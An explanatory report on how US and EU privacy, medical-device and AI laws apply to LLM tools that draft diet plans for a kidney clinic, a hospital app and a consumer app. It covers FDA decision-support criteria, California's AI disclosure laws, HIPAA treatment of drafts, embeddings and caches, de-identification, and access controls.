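The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fills part of this gap with its Health Breach Notification Rule. The rule applies to companies outside HIPAA that offer a personal health record, an electronic record that can draw on several sources and is mainly for the individual's own use. A diet app that combines a food diary with data from a fitness tracker would normally qualify, and the FTC's 2024 amendments explicitly include apps that track diet. Both theft by hackers and a company's own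 sharing of data without permission count as breaches. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a drug-discount company that had passed users' health data to advertisers. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. A company must notify the people affected within 60 days of discovering a breach, and must notify the FTC at the same time if the breach affects 500 or more people.

The FTC's rule mostly matters after something has gone wrong, whereas Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, restricts how companies handle health data in the first place. A company needs consent to collect health data beyond what the requested service requires, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it. People can have their data deleted, and can sue. The Act exempts information that HIPAA protects, but it applies to companies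 of any size, including those outside Washington that serve its residents. It also covers inferences, so if the consumer app's model works out from a food diary that someone probably has kidney disease, that guess is health data even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis.

Assembly Bill 1979, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, extends California's medical confidentiality law to companies that offer consumers a "health care chatbot" for managing their health information or a medical condition. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), the term covers generative AI that is marketed as supporting health services and uses what people tell it about their health. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027. It will probably cover a diet app that advertises help with diabetes, but it may not cover one that only counts calories.

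### The four criteria for decision-support software

Privacy law governs the data but not the quality of the advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the advice if the software is a medical device, which includes software intended to treat or prevent disease. A device maker may have to register with the FDA, notify it before selling the product, run a quality system and report injuries.

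In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the category. FDA published its current interpretation on 6 January 2026, replacing guidance from 2022, and re-issued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The consultancy Innolitics transcribed the full text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria come from the statute. To escape device regulation, software must meet all of them:

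1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
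4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The clinic tool can probably meet the first criterion, but a small added feature could change that. FDA counts a potassium result in the patient's record as medical information. It counts readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so a version that analysed them to adjust a diabetic patient's meals would be a device. Meal photographs are a less obvious risk. Under FDA's guidance, a picture taken for a non-medical purpose becomes a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. On a literal reading, that could include a photograph of a kidney patient's lunch if the tool used it to estimate the meal's potassium.

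Under the second criterion, clinical guidelines, drug labels and government recommendations all count as medical information, but FDA still oversees software that bases a specific recommendation on material nobody can trace to accepted sources. A tool that retrieves a kidney guideline and cites it in the draft therefore has a stronger case for meeting the criterion than one that relies on what the model learned in training.

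The third criterion requires a professional reader, and dietitians should qualify. FDA includes people whom a state "or other governing body" has licensed, registered or certified, and its list of professions is open-ended. The requirement on the form of the output is harder to meet. FDA accepts a list of options, ranked or not, but not a single specific treatment instruction. Where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA practises "enforcement discretion", which means the software remains a device but FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements.

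A week of kidney-friendly meals can be planned in many acceptable ways, so a tool that drafts only one plan arguably fails the criterion and does not qualify for the exception. However, one of FDA's examples suggests a broader reading of the exception. It applies the exception to software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, which a professional then reviews, revises and finalises, even though cognitive impairment also rarely has only one reasonable treatment plan. Until FDA clarifies this, the supplier could have the tool offer two or three plans that differ in substance, with the reasons for each.

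The fourth criterion is the hardest for LLMs to meet. At a March 2026 town hall for software makers, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, said that an LLM-based function may meet it if the professional can sufficiently review the basis for its recommendations. FDA recommends telling the professional which inputs the software needs, how its developers built and validated it, and what data they relied on. A supplier that licenses a commercial LLM may know little about the data used to develop it.

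One of FDA's examples, which is similar to the invented clinic, is software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease and meets the criterion. The screen identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match them, and flags any expected information missing from the record. A dietitian using such a screen would see that the medicine list was empty before approving a plan for someone who takes warfarin. The decision must also leave time for review. There is time to review a weekly menu, but not advice on what to feed a patient whose blood sugar is falling, so a tool that gives such advice would be a device.

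### Advice sent straight to patients

The hospital app fails the third criterion because its readers are patients. FDA states that software giving treatment recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One example is an insulin calculator that uses a diabetic patient's carbohydrate intake, blood sugar and expected activity. The calculator fails the third criterion because the user is not a professional, and the fourth because the decision is urgent. When asked about ultrasound software that a patient uses under medical oversight, Faruq and Deoras replied that recommendations to the patient would still fail.

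The hospital could route every answer through a dietitian, so that the software would advise a professional, not the patient, but it would have to include follow-up questions. If a patient with a reviewed plan later asks the app whether they can swap the rice for potatoes, and the model answers without a dietitian's review, that answer is a recommendation to a patient. FDA assesses a product's functions separately, so the drafting function could be exempt while the chat function is a device.

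A tool that counts as a device does not always go through a full FDA review. FDA notes on its page for *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that its existing digital health policies still apply to software for patients, and some of them waive enforcement for low-risk functions. The hospital should ask its supplier to state in writing which policy it relies on and for which functions.

### Where healthy eating becomes treatment

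The consumer app relies on a separate exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating or preventing disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also issued on 6 January, explains how the agency applies it. An app may claim to encourage healthy eating or help with weight loss, but not to treat obesity or an eating disorder. It may also record what someone eats and alert the user, a relative or a health care provider to unhealthy habits.

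The app may also mention diseases that are widely accepted to be affected by lifestyle, such as heart disease, high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. The claim must closely follow one of two wordings, that the app "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. One permitted example is an app that tracks calories and helps the user manage a healthy eating plan, which may help with living well with type 2 diabetes.

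Suppose the consumer app now invites users to enter their latest potassium result and sets them a daily limit. That is treatment guidance for a disease, and describing the app as a wellness product in the app store would not change that. An LLM can also give such guidance without its maker adding a feature. For example, a user might type that she has advanced kidney disease and ask what to have for dinner, and the model might write a menu that restricts potassium. The company could instruct the model to decline and refer her to a dietitian, but it would then need to test whether the model does so reliably.

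The law firm Covington warned in *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) that the revised guidance introduces ambiguities. One is in a passage that disqualifies products whose labels or functions refer to specific diseases, a page after FDA approves the sentence about type 2 diabetes. The passage probably applies only to products that measure the body, because it follows a discussion of wearable sensors, but its wording is general.

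FDA's test for low risk is also a poor fit for diet advice. A product fails the test if it is invasive, is implanted, or uses an intervention or technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific controls. A calorie target doesn't obviously meet any of these criteria, yet some people with eating disorders report that calorie-tracking apps have helped keep them ill. FDA cautions that coverage by the wellness policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

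### The dispute over FDA's lighter approach

FDA loosened its approach after years of complaints about the 2022 guidance. The law firm King & Spalding argued in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that FDA had added conditions to the third criterion that are not in the statute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that other critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, made similar arguments and said the conditions held back new tools. The critics had a point, because in 2022 FDA treated software that calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease as a device even if a doctor could check the result against a published formula. FDA now waives enforcement for a long-term heart risk score based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test.

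The change is smaller than some headlines implied. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026) says the two documents are not wholesale revisions, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. The statutory criteria are the same, but FDA moved its concern about urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth and added the exception for a single appropriate recommendation.

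The case against the lighter approach is that it depends on reviewers noticing bad advice. Mia Bonta, the legislator behind California's AB 1979, cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026). FDA acknowledges automation bias in its guidance but links it mainly to urgent decisions. No single meal plan is urgent at the invented clinic, but its dietitians are still under time pressure because each has 25 to review in a day alongside other work.

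The fourth criterion also concerns what the maker intends and what the screen shows, so software can meet it without anyone measuring how many errors its reviewers catch. Deoras, when asked what usability evidence would show that review is adequate, said FDA had no specific recommendations, although it may request such evidence if it doubts that a product qualifies. Unlike device makers, makers of exempt software don't have to report injuries to FDA. If the same fault harmed one patient at each of ten clinics, the cases might never be connected.

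For the clinic tool, the lighter approach still seems reasonable. Dietitians know the subject, and requiring FDA clearance for software that quotes guidelines to them would delay useful tools for little gain. But under the exemption, the clinic itself has to establish that its reviewers catch dangerous drafts, and a supplier's statement that its product is "not a device" is not evidence that they do.

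### California's notice on AI-written messages

FDA's exemption does not displace state law. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their health. AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030 (2024)* (2024) requires each message to disclose that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. A letter or email must carry the disclosure at the beginning, an online chat must display it throughout, and a phone call must include it at the start and end. Appointment and billing messages are exempt. The hospital app must therefore display the disclosure throughout every conversation about a patient's diet. The consumer app's maker is not a health facility, so the law does not apply to it.

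Legislators amended the bill in 2024 to exempt written messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed, according to the Medical Board of California (2024). The final text sets no standard for how careful the review must be, so skimming a plan for 20 seconds removes the need for a notice just as checking every food against the medicine list does.

It is unclear whether a dietitian's review counts as a provider's review under California's AB 3030. The law defines a provider as someone "licensed or certified pursuant to Division 2" of the state's Business and Professions Code. The chapter on dietitians is in Division 2, as Justia's *2020 California Code* (2020) shows, but it sets out who may use the title "registered dietitian" and does not create a state licence. The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics describes California as protecting the title without requiring state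 licensure or certification.

A clinic could argue that registration is a form of certification, that Division 2 recognises it, and that legislators wanted a qualified human to read the message. The opposing argument is that nobody can be certified "pursuant to" a chapter that provides for no certificate. This fits the wording of the law better, though the clinic's argument fits its purpose. The same dietitian might therefore count as a health care professional for FDA but not as a provider under AB 3030. The invented clinic can avoid the problem by adding the two-sentence notice to every plan, or by having a doctor or licensed nurse read the plans as well.

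AB 1979 raises the same difficulty because it uses the same definition. From 2027, clinics must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed providers can exercise independent judgement when an AI system informs their care. Clinics also must not let AI independently perform any function that legally requires a professional licence. California does not license dietitians, so writing a diet plan might not count, but changing a patient's warfarin or insulin dose clearly would. An earlier version would have barred clinical decisions based solely on a system's output, but legislators deleted this in July, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences.

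The governor also vetoed AB 2575, which addressed how clinicians are protected when they override decision-support software and who is responsible when they don't, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The clinic's own policy should give dietitians the right to reject any draft. If the clinic later accepts patients from other states, it will have to check its dietitians' licences, because the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics advises practitioners to be licensed in each patient's state if that state offers a licence.

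### Medical devices and high-risk AI in the EU

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating or alleviating a disease, regardless of who reads its output. EU law has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose advice a professional can review. A tool that drafts kidney diets for dietitians in Lyon would therefore be a device, as would the hospital app. Software for general lifestyle and well-being is not a device, so the consumer app could stay outside the regulation if it only gave advice on healthy eating.

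The device's risk class then determines how the EU's AI Act treats it. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, and it moves up to IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A mistaken potassium limit could cause either, so a supplier that proposes class IIa for a kidney tool should have to explain why. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device before sale. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is "high-risk" under the AI Act if the device needs this outside assessment. High-risk systems must meet further requirements for risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight.

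In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone these duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage of patients, the duties now start on 2 December 2027. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so the delay does not allow a supplier to sell an unassessed kidney tool. Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a supplier that replaces the underlying LLM every few months may soon lose the exemption.

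Other EU rules apply to the consumer app even if it is not a device. EU data protection law restricts the use of health data, and since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Both laws can apply to a US company that serves people in the EU, even if it keeps its servers in the US.

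## Treating model outputs as protected health information

HIPAA's duties apply to protected health information (PHI), so the hypothetical clinic has to decide which of the files its tool produces count as PHI. The patient's record clearly does. Menus that no clinician wrote, drafts that a dietitian rejected and rows of numbers in a search index are less obvious cases, but most of them count too.

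### The definition, part by part

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines protected health information (PHI) at 45 CFR 160.103. "Health information" is information in any form that a health care provider, or one of several other kinds of organisation, has "created or received". It must relate to a person's past, present or future health, their care, or payment for that care. It is "individually identifiable" if it identifies the person, or if there is a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to do so. Individually identifiable health information is PHI in any medium, with a few exclusions such as certain school records and the records of people who died more than 50 years ago.

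The definition of health information does not require a human author. It covers information "created or received" by a health care provider, so it includes a plan generated inside the clinic as well as a letter from another hospital. Even if the draft's creator is considered to be the company hosting the model, which is not a health care provider, the clinic still receives the draft. The definition of a business associate also explicitly covers a contractor that "creates" PHI on a provider's behalf.

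The plan must also relate to health. If a menu caps potassium at 2 grams a day and leaves out oranges, tomatoes and salt substitutes, an informed reader will guess that the person has kidney disease. The guess could be wrong, since some blood pressure medicines also raise potassium, but the plan would still relate to the person's condition. A plan can relate to health without hinting at an illness, because the regulation's definition of "health care" includes counselling and assessment concerning someone's physical condition. An ordinary menu of porridge and lentils that the clinic prepares for a patient therefore relates to that patient's care.

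Whether the plan identifies anyone depends on what accompanies it. A sheet of low-potassium menus in the waiting room identifies nobody, but the same menus filed under a patient's record number identify that patient, even if the text contains no name. If the clinic's receptionist is also a patient there, her meal plan is PHI, because the exclusion for employment records covers only what the clinic holds in its role as her employer.

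### The test applied to each item

The table applies the definition to what the clinic's tool produces or stores.

| Item | PHI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | It combines a patient's results, medicines and diagnoses, usually with dates or a record number. |
| Draft | Yes, as soon as the model writes it | The clinic or its contractor created it for one patient's care, and the definition does not depend on approval. |
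| Rejected draft | Yes | It still concerns the same patient, even if it gets the diagnosis wrong. |
| Final plan | Yes | It records the care that the patient received. |
| Embedding | Yes, if it comes from patient text | Someone may be able to recover the text or follow a link back to the record. An embedding of a published guideline is not PHI. |
| Cached answer | Yes, if a patient's data shaped it | It can carry that patient's details into a later answer. A stored reply to a general question, with no link to a patient, is not PHI. |
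| Log entry | Usually | A time and a record number show that someone received care. A note that the server restarted does not. |
| Reviewer's comment | Yes, while it is linked to a patient | "Missed the warfarin" reveals a medicine. |
| Test set built from real cases | Yes, until someone de-identifies it | Copying a record for testing does not change what it reveals. |

Embeddings are the easiest item to misjudge, because a list of several hundred numbers looks anonymous but can reveal the text it came from. In 2023 researchers at Cornell University trained a model to turn embeddings back into text. It reproduced 92% of short passages exactly and recovered full names from clinical notes. That result applied to particular embedding models and to passages of about 32 tokens (roughly two dozen words), so a long diet history would be harder to recover. The clinic's index also has a simpler weakness,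 which is that a search tool has to return the original passage and so normally stores each embedding beside that passage or a pointer to it.

A cache stores answers so the system can reuse them for similar requests, which saves time and money. If the tool matches requests by similarity without checking which patient they concern, one patient with kidney disease could receive another kidney patient's menu, including a remark about that patient's insulin. The clinic can prevent this by reusing each saved answer only for the same patient, or by caching only answers to general questions.

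### Two ways to de-identify, and why diet records resist both

HIPAA stops restricting health information once the clinic has properly de-identified it. One accepted method, called "safe harbor", requires the clinic to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient and to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, record numbers, email addresses, full-face photographs, most geographic detail below the state level, any date about the patient more precise than the year, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The clinic must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains.

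Even reducing dates to the year makes a test set less useful, because testers cannot tell whether the tool relied on an outdated potassium result.

Free text is harder to de-identify. A diet history might mention that the patient's daughter brings soup on Sundays from the restaurant she owns in Fresno. Software finds telephone numbers easily because they follow a pattern, but this sentence follows none and could lead a reader to the family in minutes. If each of the example clinic's 500 weekly prompts contained four identifiers and the software removed 99% of them, 20 of the 2,000 identifiers would remain each week. Safe harbor doesn't allow any of these identifiers to remain, so somebody would have to read the text as well.

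The other method is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must find only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. HIPAA sets no numerical threshold, so an expert may let the clinic keep dates if the other details are common enough.

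Experts often ask how many people share the traits visible in a record. If $k$ people share them, someone guessing at random has a $1/k$ chance of choosing the right one. Rare diets make $k$ small. Suppose the invented clinic has 4,000 patients, of whom 40% have type 2 diabetes, 5% take warfarin and 1% are vegan. If these traits are independent, the expected number of patients with all of them is

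$4{,}000 \times 0.40 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.8$

A record with this combination therefore probably belongs to the only such patient at the clinic. A neighbour who knows that she goes there, is vegan and takes warfarin could find her record and learn the rest. Someone who does not know where she receives care would have to consider a much larger population, so the expert's answer depends on who will get the data. The clinic could delete the unusual records, but it most needs to test the tool on patients like these, who have several conflicting restrictions.

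### Contracts with the supplier and the model's host

The tool's supplier often rents the LLM from another company. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a subcontractor that handles PHI for a business associate is also a business associate. The clinic therefore needs a contract with the supplier, and the supplier needs one with the LLM's host. A host that promises to delete every prompt immediately still needs a contract, because it has received PHI and created more. A clinic can share PHI with another provider for treatment without such a contract, but a supplier that runs software for the clinic is acting as a contractor and cannot rely on this exception, even if it employs dietitians.

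The contract must set out what the supplier may do with PHI and require it to safeguard the data, report breaches and impose the same restrictions on its subcontractors. It must also require the supplier to help with patients' requests for their records, and to return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if feasible. The supplier can delete stored prompts but may be unable to remove one patient's influence from a model already trained on them. Models also sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, so the clinic should settle whether the supplier may use its data for training before it sends any.

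With limited exceptions, a contractor may not use PHI in ways that the clinic itself could not. Adjusting the tool so that it makes fewer mistakes with the clinic's own patients can count as quality improvement, for which HIPAA does not require patients' permission. Training a general model that the supplier sells to other customers would normally require each patient's authorisation or properly de-identified data. A supplier might argue that such training falls under the exception for a contractor's own "management and administration". The clinic should rule out this interpretation in the contract, because it would stretch a provision about running a business to cover making products.

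The supplier needs the contract's permission to de-identify PHI and keep the resulting data, because de-identification is itself a use of PHI. If the supplier offers a discount in return for identifiable training data, this may count as a sale of PHI, which requires patients' authorisation even when the payment is not in cash.

### When a draft contains another patient's results

If retrieval pulls the laboratory results of another patient with the same surname into a draft, and the dietitian notices and discards the draft, the clinic probably has no breach to report, though it would still need to fix the retrieval fault. HIPAA makes an exception for staff who see PHI unintentionally and in good faith while doing their jobs.

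If a clinic sends a patient a plan containing another patient's results, HIPAA presumes a breach. The clinic can rebut the presumption only with a risk assessment showing a low probability that the information was compromised. The assessment must cover how sensitive and identifiable the information is, who received it, whether that person saw it, and what the clinic has done to limit the harm. The clinic might be able to show a low probability if staff withdrew an unread portal message within minutes, but probably not if the wrong patient had read the plan.

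The hypothetical clinic must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more patients, the clinic must also notify the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) within the same period. It must report smaller breaches yearly. A misdirected email usually affects one person, but a faulty cache could affect every draft the clinic produces and could reach 500 patients in a week.

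If the supplier discovers the fault, it has up to 60 days under HIPAA to tell the clinic. Patients could keep following each other's diets during that time, so the contract should set a deadline of a few days at most. A supplier that trains on prompts in violation of its contract has also misused PHI, and the clinic must assess this as a possible breach even if no outsider saw the data.

### The patient's copy and the 2026 Privacy Rule

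Patients have a right to copies of the PHI in their "designated record set". The set includes their medical and billing records, and any other records that the clinic uses, in whole or in part, to make decisions about individuals. The approved diet plan is part of the set, wherever the clinic stores it.

Providers will soon have 15 calendar days to answer these requests, down from 30, with one possible extension of up to 30 days (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). HHS proposed changes to HIPAA's Privacy Rule on 21 January 2021 (HHS, *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Care Coordination*) and published the final rule on 19 November 2026. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027 (US Government Accountability Office, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

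Providers have 240 days from publication to comply, 60 before the rule takes effect and 180 after. A strict count ends on Saturday 17 July 2027. *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) gives the date as Monday 19 July. The dates differ because the rule takes effect 61 days after publication, and 180 days from then is a Sunday.

To use the extension, a provider must write to the patient within the first 15 days, giving the reason for the delay and a completion date. Gayed notes that shorter state deadlines still apply. California already requires providers to supply copies within 15 days and let patients inspect their records within five working days, so the hypothetical clinic should not need the extra months to prepare.

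Retrieving records from the supplier may be the harder task. The federal deadline is the same when a contractor holds the records, according to HIPAA Path's *HIPAA's 15-Day Access Rule Is an Operational Test*, a compliance blog post written with AI. The post also gives 18 January 2028 as the latest date for updating existing contracts with business associates, which the clinic should check against the rule itself. A clinic with a valid older contract that sets no time limit for exports could therefore miss the federal deadline if its supplier took three weeks to export a file.

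Patients can also request their data through a personal health app. *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (Health Data Management, 2026) explains that the right of access covers these requests if the provider can produce the data in the form the app needs. The rule distinguishes apps that serve the individual from products that act for a health care organisation. The hospital app from the previous section acts for the hospital, so it is not a personal health app, but the consumer diet app could be one. Transfers to a personal health app must be free. However, HIPAA usually does not protect the app's copy of the data, and the app's maker could infer kidney disease from one week of menus.

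Easier transfers might also make the clinic's drafts safer. Kristen Valdes, who runs the health data company b.well, told a November conference that she had used more than 40 patient portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease. She blamed an incident in her daughter's care on systems that had not shared a relevant contraindication, Health Data Management reported. An app that gathered the invented patient's records from every provider could show the dietitian that the clinic's medicine list is missing warfarin.

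### Whether patients can request a rejected draft

A rejected draft is PHI, but patients have a right to access it only if it belongs to the designated record set. The definition of that set does not mention drafts, and there are reasonable arguments for both including and excluding them.

The case for including the draft rests on the words "in whole or in part". A dietitian who reads a draft, decides that its potassium is too high and writes a lower limit has used the draft to make a decision about the patient. The final plan may also keep part of the draft, perhaps half of its breakfasts. The patient may have a strong interest in seeing the draft too. If it assumes she has stopped taking warfarin, it may reveal an error in her record that perhaps only she would recognise. The draft could also show whether a later injury came from the tool or from the dietitian's edit.

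A rejected draft arguably falls outside the designated record set because the clinic decided not to act on it, much like a note that a doctor throws away. HHS treats a laboratory report as part of the set only once the report is complete, and a draft is unfinished. HHS also excludes quality-assessment files that providers use for general business decisions, and rejected drafts resemble these files if the clinic keeps them only to measure the tool's error rate. A patient who receives three menus together could also follow the wrong one, and reviewers might write less candid comments if they expected patients to read them.

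The case for including a draft seems stronger when a dietitian read it while deciding what to recommend and the clinic has kept it under the patient's name. The definition depends on how the clinic used the record, and rejecting a draft after reading it is a use. A dietitian is supposed to work from the draft, whereas nobody is supposed to treat a patient on the basis of an incomplete laboratory report, so the comparison with laboratory reports is weaker than it looks. The clinic could reasonably leave out a draft from silent running that no clinician saw, because it played no part in a decision about the patient.

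To reduce the risk of confusion, the clinic can mark the draft "rejected, do not follow" and attach the reason, which is simpler than refusing to release it. HIPAA does let a provider withhold records if a licensed health professional judges that access is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety, but a clear label would remove most of the danger. If the clinic deletes rejected drafts after a set time, it should not delete one that a patient has already requested.

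### Inferred health data in the EU

EU data protection law defines health data by what it reveals about a person, whoever holds it. The consumer app's inference that a user has kidney disease is therefore health data in the EU, as it is under Washington State's law. The app's maker would normally need the user's explicit consent to process it. A clinic in Lyon could instead rely on a provision for health care by professionals bound by secrecy.

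The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the definition of sensitive data broadly. In 2022 it ruled in a Lithuanian case that information counts as sensitive if someone can deduce a protected fact from it, such as sexual orientation from a partner's name. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In a 2024 case closer to diet advice, it held that customers' online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies were health data, even when the medicines needed no prescription and may have been for someone else. On this reasoning, a low-potassium menu in a named person's account would almost certainly qualify as health data.

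The EU's right of access is also broader than HIPAA's, because it covers personal data in general and has no equivalent of the designated record set. A patient in Lyon would have a good claim to a rejected draft, subject to other people's rights. The clinic would have a month to respond and could extend that by two more. The patient's claim to reviewers' comments is less certain. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice held that immigration officials' legal analysis of an application was not itself the applicant's personal data, but in 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. A reviewer's remark that the plan ignores the patient's potassium result seems closer to the examiner's comments.

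Unlike HIPAA's safe harbor, EU law has no list of identifiers whose removal is enough to make data anonymous. Data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no such means of identifying the person, though it remains personal data for the organisation that keeps the key. A US test set that meets the safe harbor standard could therefore still be personal data in the EU, depending on who receives it.

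### The cost to research and quality checks

A clinic can still study the tool's mistakes when almost everything is labelled as PHI. HIPAA lets it use PHI without patients' authorisation to assess and improve the quality of its care, as long as it limits the data to what the task needs. The invented clinic could therefore read a month of rejected drafts and count how many broke a potassium limit. Researchers may still object, with some reason, that the label will limit such studies and make patients less safe.

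HIPAA also permits a supplier to combine PHI from several clinics to analyse their quality of care, if its contracts with the clinics allow it. Pooling matters because makers of exempt software do not have to report injuries to FDA. If the same fault harmed one patient at each of ten clinics, pooled records might be the only way to notice the pattern.

The restrictions are tighter for research meant to produce general knowledge, such as a published comparison of models. Researchers usually need patients' authorisation or a waiver from a review board. Alternatively, they can use a "limited data set", which omits names, record numbers and other direct identifiers but may include dates and towns. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. If the dates are kept, researchers could test whether a tool detects an out-of-date potassium result. Someone still has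 to find and remove names in the free text, and the data remains PHI, so researchers can't simply post it online as a public benchmark.

Small clinics will find this burdensome. An expert determination costs money, and invented cases are an imperfect substitute for real ones, as simulated patients were for real people in the Oxford study. Some useful research will probably never happen because the data is too hard to share. HIPAA permits internal quality checks, but they don't make up for that loss.

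The clinic can avoid adding to the burden by labelling as PHI only what meets the definition. A blank prompt template, a passage from a published guideline, a model's version number and a count of 30 errors in 500 drafts do not identify anyone. If the tool stores templates separately from patient data, an engineer can fix a badly worded instruction without opening any patient records. PHI is the safer default for everything the tool derives from a patient's record, and a privacy officer can remove the label from a particular file after checking it against the definition.

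## Controlling access and storing data securely

Labelling a draft as PHI does not stop a receptionist from opening it, so the invented clinic must also decide who may see each record, enforce those decisions in software, and protect every stored copy, including those its suppliers hold.

### Who and what needs an identity

Everyone who uses the tool needs their own account. If the four dietitians shared one login, the clinic could not tell which of them had approved a plan, and if one left, it could not end that person's access without locking out the other three.

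Software needs identities too. HIPAA's Security Rule, which covers electronic PHI, requires the clinic to limit access to "persons or software programs" that have access rights, according to *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* in eCFR, the US government's online copy of the regulation. In an LLM tool, these programs include the retrieval service and the program that carries out tool calls, which are the model's requests for other software to do something, such as look up a food or open a laboratory result.

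The table gives a set of permissions for the invented clinic.

| Who or what | May see | May do | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | Full record and drafts of own patients | Request, edit, approve or reject drafts | Current care relationship |
| Physician | Full record and drafts of own patients | Comment on drafts, set potassium limits, change medicines | Current care relationship |
| Patient | Own approved plans, and other records on request | Ask questions, report changes in diet | Own login |
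| Family proxy | Approved plans of one patient | Whatever that patient has authorised | Ends when the patient withdraws it |
| Receptionist | Names, contact details, appointments | Book visits | No access to drafts |
| Administrator | Accounts and permissions, no clinical content | Add, change and close accounts | Separate login for this work |
| Vendor engineer | Prompt templates, error codes, server status | Repair the software | Patient data only for a named fault, with the clinic's approval and a time limit |
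| Retrieval service | One patient's records, plus guidelines and food data | Read only | Acts with the requesting person's permissions |
| Model's tool calls | The fields that the task needs | Look up foods, add up nutrients, save a draft | Separate software checks each call |

The retrieval service's account is the most likely to end up with too much access, because the easiest way to set it up is to let it read every record. Anyone who can query the service can then reach every record too. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the assistant has no credentials of its own and inherits exactly the permissions of the person asking. A receptionist who isn't allowed to view lab results could not get a patient's potassium result by asking such an assistant.

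The model can save a draft but cannot approve or send one. The clinic has to enforce this limit in software, because a dietitian's review offers little protection if the model can bypass it with a tool call.

### Access by role and by relationship

Role-based access control gives everyone in a given job the permissions the clinic has assigned to that job. *LLMAC* (2026) defines attribute-based access control as using facts about the user, the record, the action and the circumstances. Two useful attributes in a clinic are whether the user is treating the patient and why they want the record.

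Role-based access is easy to manage but often too broad. Suppose a clinic has four dietitians, who each treat 1,000 of its 4,000 patients. If the software checks only the role, each dietitian can open all 4,000 records, and so can anyone who steals one dietitian's password. If it also requires a care relationship with the patient, the thief can open only the records of that dietitian's 1,000 patients.

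Thornton and colleagues built a synthetic clinic with 24 users and 105 documents, which makes 2,520 possible requests. The policy permitted 259 of them. Checking roles alone would have permitted 626, including 367 in which the user had a suitable role but no authorised relationship with the person the document was about. The ratio depends on how the researchers staffed the clinic, but the problem will arise anywhere that several clinicians share a role.

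Purpose is harder to check, since anyone can choose "treatment" from a menu, but the software can infer it from the task a person has opened. For example, a dietitian doing the monthly quality check needs to see rejected drafts for patients she does not treat, but not their names. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) points out that roles also cannot easily accommodate individual patients' wishes. A patient may want to stop a neighbour who works at the clinic from seeing her record, whatever his job.

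These finer rules depend on lists that go out of date. If a dietitian falls ill and nobody reassigns her patients, her colleagues cannot open that day's 25 drafts. The invented clinic could reasonably require a role and a care relationship for all clinical work, and check the purpose of access only where no care relationship exists. It could also make sure someone can reassign patients within minutes.

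### The minimum-necessary rule and treatment

HIPAA generally requires reasonable steps to limit the use and sharing of PHI to the minimum needed for the purpose. According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, this standard does not apply when a health care provider requests or receives PHI for treatment. If a clinic asks a hospital for a list of a patient's medicines to plan her diet, neither side has to shorten the list. NCVHS (2016), a committee that advises HHS on health data, recommended keeping this exception unchanged.

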